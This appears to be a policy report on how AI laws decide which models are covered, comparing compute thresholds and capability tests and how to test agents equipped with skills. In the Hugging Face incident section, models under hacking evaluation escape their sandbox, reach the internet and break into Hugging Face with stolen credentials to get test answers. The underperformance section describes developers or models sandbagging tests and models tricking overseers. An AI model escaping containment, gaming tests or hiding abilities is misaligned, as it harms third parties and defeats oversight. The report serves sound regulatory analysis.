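The new threshold would also miss some of the models that matter most for skills. GLM-5 and DeepSeek's largest V4 model are both estimated to fall below it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took only about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, if DeepSeek used as much text as it did for the model's predecessor. To include that model, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about a third of Anthropic's proposal. A training run of that size would cost about $4.4 million at the same rental price, so the rule would cover more of the companies Sacks is worried about.

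### Weaker open-weight models with good skills

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it, watch how people use it or stop users from removing safeguards. Goemans and colleagues say that model-level governance depends largely on closed models staying ahead of open ones.

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, they can therefore expect open models to have it before long, and governments can start to prepare even without knowing how much compute the next open model will use.

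A good skill can shorten or remove the wait for a new base model. GLM 5.1 passed GPT-5.5's original SkillsBench score as soon as it received skills. In Vals AI's run of the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat Claude Fable 5.1 even though both used skills.

A closed model can regain its lead when it gets the same help, as GPT-5.5 did over GLM 5.1. Whether the lead matters depends on the danger. A company defending its network benefits if its own AI is better than an attacker's. A better model elsewhere offers much less protection against someone using AI to make a biological weapon, because that danger depends on whether the weaker system can do the work at all.

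The case for concern is therefore strongest for capable open-weight models just below a threshold, especially on tasks where they lack only a reliable procedure. It is weak for very small models, which often can't follow a good skill. The evidence comes mainly from ordinary professional work, and it doesn't show that skills would help a weaker model break into a network.

### The Hugging Face incident

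An incident can also fall outside the law for reasons unrelated to training compute. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. KQED reports that the models found an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet.

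The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and other methods. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

California concluded that the incident didn't meet SB 53's harm threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer has to report a loss of control over its model that causes death or injury. The break-in caused neither, and it didn't cause harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, but KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation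 OpenAI was running.

A lower compute threshold wouldn't have changed this result, because the reporting rules would have excluded the incident for a model of any size. The incident also happened before one of the models was released, so a safety assessment timed for release would have come too late for that model, with or without skills.

European law may leave similar gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the EU's duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that regulators should interpret it according to its purpose so that such cases are reported. It also cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

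In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency office. Under its proposal, companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. This would remove the main reason the Hugging Face incident was not covered. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

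The plan could also help keep assessments up to date. It calls for independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Evaluators could retest a model after its release with the skills people were using by then.

It's less clear whether the plan would cover models below the threshold. The governor's announcement refers to standards for all AI companies, while Wiblin describes standards for large frontier companies. If legislators choose the narrower group and keep SB 53's definitions, the law still won't cover a company that adds skills to a smaller model.

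The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes them. Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, though legislators could make it take effect sooner with an urgency measure or a special session.

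## Rules triggered by measured capability

Under a capability trigger, duties begin when a model or system reaches a set result on a test of what it can do. The amount of computation used in training doesn't matter, so the same duties can apply to a model trained with 10^24 operations and one trained with 10^26. Such a rule can account for the capability that skills add if testers supply skills during the test and repeat it when better ones appear.

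### The parts of a capability trigger

A lawmaker who writes a capability trigger has to settle five things:

1. **The ability.** It should be specific enough to test, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software.
2. **The test.** This includes the tasks, the harness, the tools and skills available, and the number of attempts.
3. **The result.** A set score separates models with duties from models without them.
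4. **The tester.** It could be the developer, a licensed company or a government agency.
5. **The duty.** A model that reaches the result might need stronger security, an outside review or permission before release.

SkillsBench measures ordinary professional work, but its scores show how much a capability rule can depend on whether models are tested with skills. If a law covered every model that completed at least half of the 87 tasks, five of the eight models in the earlier table would qualify with skills, but only GPT-5.5 would qualify without them.

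One of the five, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 50.1%. The margin of error on a score from 261 attempts is about 6 points either way, so a second run could easily put the model below the threshold. A law therefore also needs a rule for close results, such as a repeat test or a presumption that the model is covered.

A high score is also better evidence of what an agent can do than a low score is of what it can't. An agent that breaks into a test network has shown that it has the ability. An agent that fails may lack the ability, or only the right instructions, as with the hedge-fund task.

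### Executive Order 14409

The United States adopted a capability trigger in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order contains no compute threshold. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a set of tests and a procedure for reviewing models.

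The tests are a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to decide what test result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The review is voluntary for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government can choose together. Because the government's access period comes before the partners' early access, it may end well before the public release.

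In terms of the five parts, the ability is hacking, the tester is the government, the tests and the required result are secret, and the order imposes no binding duty. The order covers only one kind of danger, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The label does have a defensive use, since the order asks CISA to help government agencies and critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to covered frontier models where appropriate.

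The administration finished the procedure in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but didn't publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covers. Axios reported, based on three unnamed sources, that it covers closed models and exempts open-source ones, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). If so, the review leaves out the models that anyone can download and combine with skills.

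### How voluntary the review is

Section 3 expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed either without a basis in statute.

The government nevertheless restricted two releases that summer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public use. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration approved a broad release in early July.

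The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the scheme voluntary in name only, because other developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's statement supports the claim that government requests now affect release dates. However, the pressure came from export controls, which the order did not create. Both episodes happened before the agencies had finished the review procedure, so they don't show how the government would treat a company that declined to take part.

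De Mooy adds that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they end. She proposes letting the developer release the model at the deadline unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

### Whether the order covers a model or a system

The order refers to "AI models" throughout section 3 and mentions neither tools nor skills. A serious hacking test needs a harness, so the NSA's testers must choose one, and they could load skills into it. Because the tests are classified, a developer can't tell from the order whether a result comes from a model with only a few standard tools or from the strongest system the government could build.

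The order also doesn't provide for another test after release. If a model falls just short of the required result in July, and in September a security company writes a skill that would have let it reach that result, nothing in the order would start a second review. The procedure for developers doesn't fit the security company either, because the company didn't develop the model.

De Mooy argues that the label should extend from the base model to the agent system. Reviewers would examine which models call each other, which tools and data they can reach, and how one failure might cause others. Whoever assembles and deploys the system would be accountable along with the company that trained the weights. The review would cover skills because they are part of what the assembler adds.

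### Triggers in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies used capability triggers before the US government did. In their safety frameworks, they promise stronger precautions if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the practice to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. All the frameworks METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds.

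These triggers could work well for skills because the developer knows its own products and can retest a model the day it adds a skill library, without waiting for a change in the law. But the same company chooses which ability to test, how to test it and what result triggers the rules, and it usually does the testing. It can also revise the framework. Laws such as California's SB 53 require the company to publish its framework but let it set the thresholds.

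METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. The count did not include Zhipu AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, which developed several of the models that gained most from skills.

### Treating a modified model as a new one

A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes counting a modified model as a new model if its behaviour has changed enough. The EU's current one-third test is based instead on how much compute the modification uses.

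A behavioural trigger can also detect changes that a test of ability would miss. For example, fine-tuning could make a model willing to answer dangerous questions that it used to refuse, without changing what it knows.

It is hard to decide how large a change in score should trigger a rule. The hedge-fund skill, for example, greatly improved results on its own task but might move the average across SkillsBench by less than a point. A rule that required an average change of 5 points would not cover the skill, while one that required a change of 50 points on any single task would cover it but produce more false alarms. With three attempts per task, one lucky success moves that task's score by 33 points. The regulator would need many more attempts on each task, or a short list of dangerous tasks on which even a small change mattered.

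The rule would also have to define "modification" to include skills. Somebody would then have to decide which of the many combinations of skill and model to compare. A practical version would probably apply to skills that a company builds into a product, or to public skills once they become popular.

### Combining compute with capability

A law can join a compute threshold to a capability trigger in two ways. Let C be a model's training compute and s its score on a test of dangerous ability, with C* and s* as the legal lines. The law could cover a model if

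C > C* and s ≥ s*

or it could cover a model if

C > C* or s ≥ s*

The "and" rule covers fewer models. It exempts large models that turn out to be harmless, but it also exempts every small model, however capable skills make it. The "or" rule covers both large models and capable small ones. For example, if C* were 10^25 FLOP and s* were half of the SkillsBench tasks, the "and" rule would not cover GLM 5.1 because its estimated training compute is too low. The "or" rule would cover it, but only if someone tested it with skills.

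Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, recommends a two-stage version of the "and" rule. Developers would have to test every model above a compute threshold, and regulators would restrict a model only if the tests found a danger. If nothing dangerous appeared in one generation of models, regulators could raise the threshold for the next. The article also describes a form of the "or" rule, found in drafts of SB 1047, that would have covered smaller models with abilities similar to those of models at the threshold. It calls that clause "a bit of a fudge" but says such clauses are sometimes necessary in a fast-moving industry.

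Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed a law with two stages. The law would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would then have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. If a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards, one option in the framework would let an agency seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on existing models.

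Anthropic's framework would require covered developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, including any material change in what their models can do. The reports should therefore cover a powerful skill library if the developer itself supplies it.

The rules for system cards, which describe a model and its test results, are less clear. According to the framework's summary, a developer needs a new card whenever it adds "a major new capability". The detailed provision requires one only when the developer deploys a covered model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has weaker safeguards. Skills added to a model already in use might meet the summary's condition but not the provision's.

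Neither version covers a small developer's model that uses someone else's skills. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may eventually take less compute to train, and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense.

### Amodei's plan of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) gave capability a larger role. He names five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of progress.

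*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a plan that would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, first use it internally and release it. Government agencies or licensed companies would then test the model. The government could block a training run, internal use or a release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

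The plan's element on pace is a capability trigger. If a model reached a given capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level, the authorities could stop its training or deployment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The plan would apply to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier. Combined with the compute and spending tests in Anthropic's June framework, it would create a law that covers companies based on size and sets the strictness of their standards by capability.

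Capability also triggers the proposed waiting period. A frontier model much more capable than earlier ones would be barred from helping to improve the next generation for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version that starts when training ends. A skill library that made an older model much better at AI research would not start that waiting period, because the model finished training long ago.

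The evaluators would help more with skills, because access similar to an employee's would let them see which skills a company used internally and ask for another test. They would see much less of what customers built.

Critics doubt that Anthropic will press for the plan. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, said the company had supported only one federal bill, which did not try to do what Amodei's essay describes. Amodei says passing as much of the plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but experts Stanton interviewed disagreed about whether Republicans would work with them. One expected Trump to veto any AI regulation.

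### Judging the triggers by California's criteria

The practical criteria for revising SB 53's definitions (advance knowledge, simplicity and outside verification) can also be used to compare these triggers. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, advance knowledge concerns whether a developer can tell if it is covered before it begins "to train or deploy" a model.

The words "or deploy" allow some use of capability tests, because a developer can test a model before release, though not before training. The statute gives preference to earlier answers where possible, which favours compute as a trigger but does not exclude capability.

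The department must also follow a definition in federal law or regulation to the extent that it fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same figure. It could not copy the result used under Executive Order 14409, because that result is secret.

The criteria don't mention changes after release, so the table adds a question about skills.

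| Trigger | Known in advance? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Responds to skills added later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Mostly, though some compute is hard to classify | Roughly, from model size, data and cloud records | No |
| Published capability test | Before release, but not before training | Moderately, if the law fixes the conditions | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, if testers repeat it with skills |
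| Classified test (Executive Order 14409) | Only by asking the government | Yes for the developer, which receives a decision | No | The order provides no repeat test |
| Change in behaviour (Joint Research Centre) | Not until someone has made the change | No | Yes, with access to both versions | Yes, if skills count as modifications |
| Compute and capability | Compute settles who must test; the result comes later | Moderately | Partly | Only for models above the compute threshold |
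| Compute or capability | Yes for large models, no for small ones | No | Partly | Yes, if someone tests the smaller models |

Compute is the best trigger for advance knowledge and simplicity, but it doesn't account for capability added by skills. California's criteria apply only to the definitions of who is covered and don't limit what a covered developer has to do. The legislature could therefore keep a compute threshold for coverage and require covered developers to repeat capability tests when they add important skills. This approach would do reasonably well on all four questions for large models. It would not help with a model like GLM 5.1, which needs an "or" rule or a power to designate individual models, such as the one the EU has under Annex XIII.

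### Small developers and the cost of tests

Some defenders of FLOP limits care mainly about small companies. Transformer argues that a rule without a compute threshold would force every developer to run expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which would be a "death knell" for many start-ups. Regulators would also receive thousands of evaluations of models that were never likely to be dangerous. Under a FLOP limit, a small company avoids this testing and can check for itself that it is exempt.

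A compute threshold doesn't track a company's size. A well-funded start-up could exceed it, and a rich company can stay exempt by training efficiently. Anthropic's June proposal also includes a revenue and spending test, which addresses much of the complaint that its low compute threshold would burden start-ups.

Whether small companies should be exempt depends partly on how much a test costs. Running a benchmark can be cheap. If each attempt used a million tokens, three attempts at all 87 SkillsBench tasks would cost about $1,400 at the GPT-5.5 prices given earlier. A full assessment of whether a model could help with a biological weapon costs far more because it requires scientists, secure facilities and weeks of work.

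Regulators could therefore add a short, inexpensive automated test for models below the compute threshold. Small developers would run the test, or an agency would run it for them, and only models that score high would go on to a full assessment. This would weaken the objection about cost, although a short test is more likely than a full assessment to miss an ability that a model shows only when given a good skill.

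### Secret tests

A government has good reasons to keep dangerous-capability tests secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless. An attacker might also learn something from a detailed hacking test.

Developers can't predict whether a rule triggered by measured capability will apply to them. IAPS, an AI policy research institute, notes that Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify which factors decide whether a model is covered, or how much of the assessment will become public. Nobody outside the process can check whether the government treats competing companies alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results on faith in institutions.

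De Mooy proposes a compromise based on encryption export controls. For decades, the US government published the key length at which encryption products needed a licence but kept its methods of assessing them classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of automated attack that make a model subject to review and keep the test tasks secret.

A limit on encryption key length is easier to publish than a limit on hacking ability, because a company can count the bits itself. A developer learns very little from being told that its model must not score 50% on an unknown test. A description such as "breaks into a defended company network without human help" would be more useful, even though developers and officials might disagree about borderline cases. Companies that write security skills could also use it to judge when their products might matter to the regulator.

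### Deliberate underperformance

A developer that wants to avoid a duty has a reason to make its model score badly. It could give the model few attempts, leave out useful tools or choose a weak harness. Even a small drop in score could be enough to avoid the duty. Under the earlier hypothetical rule covering models that complete half the SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 without skills would be covered in OpenHands but not in Codex. Leaving out skills would usually lower a score more than changing the harness would.

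A developer could also train a model to do badly on anything that looked like a test. A capable model might do this without being trained to, if it recognised the test and had a reason to hide an ability. Common Dreams reports that some AI company employees fear their newest models are learning to trick the people who oversee them.

Written assessments have a similar weakness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could define them so that a reluctant company couldn't easily game them. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy.

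Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project take the objection further. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so approving models one at a time could endorse companies that continue to do dangerous things. They want to halt dangerous development instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. This ban would also depend on capability, so officials would still need a way to tell when a system had reached the forbidden level.

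Outside testers can make cheating harder by choosing the harness and skills themselves and by using tasks the developer hasn't seen. A compute threshold also helps, because a developer can't reduce a model's training compute by making the model perform badly. If a rule covers models that meet either the compute threshold or the capability threshold, a large model that failed every test would still be covered, and testers would have a reason to re-examine it if its score was unexpectedly low for its size.

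## Testing a deployed system together with its skills

A test score applies to one combination of base model, harness, tools, skills and running budget. A regulator has to fix all of these before the test starts, including which of the many possible skills to use.

### What a test has to fix

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the EU for outside testers. It advises them to record the model version, the company running the model and all settings that affect the result. The company matters because the same model can have different abilities when different companies run it, for example if one compresses the weights or sets a lower limit on input length.

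That guidance leaves many questions about agents to other documents. Dong and colleagues go further in their design for SkillBuffBench, which keeps the tools, the agent's memory and its internet access fixed. The table combines the two lists and adds a frozen copy of the skills.

| Part of the system | What the tester fixes | Possible error otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and the company running it | A compressed copy scores worse |
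| Harness | Product and version number | An update changes how the agent finds skills |
| Tools | The same list for every harness | A harness with more built-in tools appears to gain less from skills |
| Skills | A frozen copy of every file | An author edits a public skill between tests |
| Memory | Off, with a new workspace for each attempt | Notes from one attempt help with the next |
| Internet | Only the services a task needs | The agent looks up the answer |
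| Running budget | Limits on tokens, time and submissions | Extra compute looks like an effect of the skill |
| Safeguards | On or off | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |

The harness needs particular care, because it affects how well a model uses its skills. Li and colleagues ran three models both in their own developer's harness and in OpenHands:

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
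|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |

Opus scored almost the same in both harnesses without skills, but 8.1 points higher in Claude Code with them. A regulator who compared the harnesses without skills would have concluded that the choice of harness hardly mattered. That gap is close to the margin of error for two such scores, but Gemini shows nearly the same pattern, and all three models gained more from skills in their own developer's harness.

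One harness is therefore not enough when a result is close to a legal threshold. Testers could run the system in both the developer's own product and a widely used open-source harness, then apply the rule to the higher score.

### Comparing results with and without skills

In a paired test, the system attempts the same tasks with and without skills, and nothing else changes. Because both scores cover equally hard tasks, the difference between them is a fair estimate of what the skills added.

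Dong and colleagues also plan to measure the score with an installed library, which is the best guide to how the system performs in ordinary use. For deliberate misuse, a test with hand-picked skills is more informative, because an attacker with one goal can spend days choosing them.

The score without skills is useful when a new model arrives, because it lets testers separate improvements in the model from improvements in the skill library. For the legal decision, a regulator should use the higher of the two scores on a dangerous task, because some SkillsBench tasks went worse with skills and an attacker can remove a skill that doesn't help. Choosing the higher score also favors lucky runs, so testers should repeat the better run before relying on it.

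### How the running budget changes measured ability

Most tests stop an agent when it has used a set number of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined the effect of that limit in 2026. *More compute, more capability* treats ability as a curve of scores at different token budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on the agent's ability.

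Agents solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. One longer exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. At the GPT-5.5 prices used earlier, about $5.50 per million tokens, each attempt would cost about $14 with the smaller budget and $275 with the larger one. A regulator who tested only with the smaller budget would underestimate both what current models can do and how fast models are improving, because the trend among models released over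 the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

Extra tokens don't help on every kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks unrelated to hacking, comparing scores at the usual published token budgets with scores at much larger ones. Scores rose by 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects. They rose by only 0.3 points on both a medical benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs.

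The figure for software is low partly because existing tests already allow large token budgets, up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A regulator therefore has to find the budget at which scores on each test level off, and can't use one token limit for all of them.

An agent's score also depends on how many answers it can submit. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't. Testing with this feedback suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. It would overstate an agent's usefulness for work in which nobody can check the answer.

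Research on other tasks suggests that the gains eventually shrink. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points, because if an agent makes eleven attempts, the best is ten times as likely to be among the first ten as to be the eleventh. Several agents improved faster than this at small budgets by building on their own earlier work, but all of them fell below that rate by the largest budgets.

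Past that point, several separate attempts should achieve more than one long attempt, as long as somebody can identify the best. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that long runs reached a plateau, while the models' difficulty in picking out a correct solution limited the gains from parallel attempts. Its experiments left out methods that summarise earlier text to make room for more work. AISI's agents used such a method, which may be one reason they kept improving for longer.

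None of these experiments measured how skills and running budgets interact. A skill might spare the agent a search that it could otherwise complete with a larger budget, in which case the gain from skills would shrink as the budget grew. Or it might show the agent how to check its work, and so help it make better use of the extra tokens. A paired test at a large budget would settle this for a given system. Testers wouldn't need separate runs at smaller budgets, because they could record how many tokens each success took and calculate the success rate at each smaller budget from the same attempts.

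### Why testers can't try every combination

Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 public skills. The number of different pairs that can be chosen from n skills is

n(n − 1) / 2 = 2,014,000 × 2,013,999 / 2 ≈ 2.03 × 10^12

or about two trillion. Trying each pair once on a single task, with a million tokens per attempt, would cost about $11 trillion for one model in one harness. There are also about 1.4 × 10^18 groups of three.

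Testing skills one at a time is more realistic. One attempt with each public skill on one task would cost about $11 million, which a government could afford for a few very dangerous tasks. Making three attempts with each skill on all 87 SkillsBench tasks would cost $2.9 billion. Both tests would miss any ability that appears only when two skills work together, such as when one skill finds a software flaw and another turns it into an attack.

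Most combinations of skills are irrelevant to any particular danger, so experts can narrow the list. Twenty skills that seem relevant make only 190 pairs. Testers could also load all twenty together, check whether the agent succeeds, and then remove one at a time to see which ones matter. That takes 21 runs, but it can fail if skills interfere with each other. Li and colleagues leave open whether the effect of a combination can be predicted from the effects of its parts.

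The result also depends on the experts' judgement, since they may overlook a skill whose description sounds harmless. A pass shows only that the system is safe with the skills they tried.

### A result near the legal line

Take the earlier hypothetical law, which covers any system that completes at least half of 87 tasks. Assume that the tasks are independent and the system attempts each once. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error is

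SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 87) = 5.4 points, so the margin is about 10 points. A system that passes 39 of the 87 tasks scores 45%, with an interval from about 34% to 55%, so the test can't distinguish it from a system whose true pass rate is 50%.

Repeating each task helps less than adding new tasks. The margin of 6 points given earlier for SkillsBench assumed that all 261 attempts were independent, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If ρ measures how closely they agree, from 0 to 1, the three attempts at each task are worth

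261 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent attempts. With perfect agreement this comes to 87, and the margin returns to 10 points. The smaller margin is right if the law cares only about these exact tasks. The larger one is safer if the tasks stand for a wider ability, such as breaking into company networks in general.

If testers then add skills and the system passes 54 tasks, its score rises to 62%, a gain close to the SkillsBench average. The interval around that score runs from about 52% to 72%, entirely above the line. A smaller gain might not be enough. The 3 points that Claude Opus 4.6 gained from searching public skills would raise this system's score only to 48%.

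Pairing makes the gain itself easier to measure. Say the skills turned b = 18 failures into passes and c = 3 passes into failures, for a net gain of 15 tasks, or 17 points. The standard error depends only on the tasks whose result changed:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 4.9 points

The margin is therefore about 10 points, compared with 15 if the two runs had used different sets of tasks. The testers can be confident that the skills helped, even though they can't say whether the system was above or below the line without them.

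A test would need about 780 tasks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a system that scores 45% from one that scores 50%. Statistical methods can recover some precision without adding tasks, but they can't make up for a test that is too short. NIST, the US standards institute, applied one such method, a generalised linear mixed model, to results from 22 AI models and reports that this method often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

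The law also has to say who bears the burden of proof. A developer can show that its system is below the line only if the system passes at most 34 of the 87 tasks. A regulator can show that it is above the line only if it passes at least 53. If it passes between 35 and 52, neither side can prove its case, and the side with the burden loses. Placing the burden on the developer has the practical advantage of giving a developer with a borderline system a reason to pay for a longer and more precise test.

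### Testing with the best known skills

Davidson and colleagues, who proposed compute-equivalent gain, recommend in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that testers use the best available enhancements when they look for dangerous abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice must similarly use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The examples include test-time compute, scaffolding and tools but don't mention skills by name. Still, a tester who left out a well-known skill would find it hard to claim that the methods were state of the art.

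The best skill known will often be one that testers have improved themselves. If they improve it on the same tasks they use for the final score, they may only be fitting it to those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the tasks to improve the skill and 20–30% for the final score. With 87 tasks, that leaves 17 to 26 for the score, and the margin of error grows to between 19 and 24 points. Keeping 87 tasks for the score would require 290 to 435 in total.

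The separation matters less for an attacker with a single target, who doesn't need a skill that works on other targets. Testers can copy that situation by letting the agent revise its skills on the dangerous task itself. Tan and colleagues' experiments on SkillsBench worked this way, so they are a reasonable model for this kind of threat.

### Leaving a safety margin

The best skills available at the time of a test may soon be out of date. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, in which precautions begin at a lower level of ability than the one that causes concern. Their example is a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. Testers need 22 attempts at a task for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 10% of the time.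 With only three attempts, they would see no successes 73% of the time.

SkillsBench makes it possible to check how well a margin would have worked. Eight of the 15 models in OpenHands completed at least half the tasks with skills. A regulator who tested them only without skills could have lowered the line to allow for the expected gain:

| Margin (points) | Line without skills | Models covered | Missed, though they reach 50% with skills | Covered, though they stay below 50% |
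|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 17 | 33% | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 24 | 26% | 12 | 0 | 4 |

A margin equal to the average gain would have missed GLM 5.1, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which all gained more than the average. A margin large enough to include them would also have covered four models that stayed below the line even with skills. Testing with skills avoids both mistakes for skills that already exist, so the margin only has to allow for later improvements. Nobody knows how large those will be. The 24-point margin works here only because it was chosen after the results were known.

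Some developers already use margins but give few details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 25% on how it accounts for improvements after training, and asked which enhancements the company had used and how it had forecast later ones. The company says it may test more often, or change the score that triggers an alert, if progress is faster than its safety buffer allows for. The EU's code, however, requires developers to quantify their safety margin before release, taking into account the limits of their tests, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

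Davidson and colleagues think a developer could use a smaller margin if it monitored how customers used its model and could block dangerous enhancements. A developer can do this when it runs the model on its own service, but an open-weight model needs the full margin because its developer can't see what people add to it.

### Asking what a given attacker could achieve

No one can measure the highest ability that anyone could get out of a model. Goemans and colleagues write that developers increasingly ask the more practical question of what an actor with given resources could achieve in a given time. The answer sets the skills and budget for a test.

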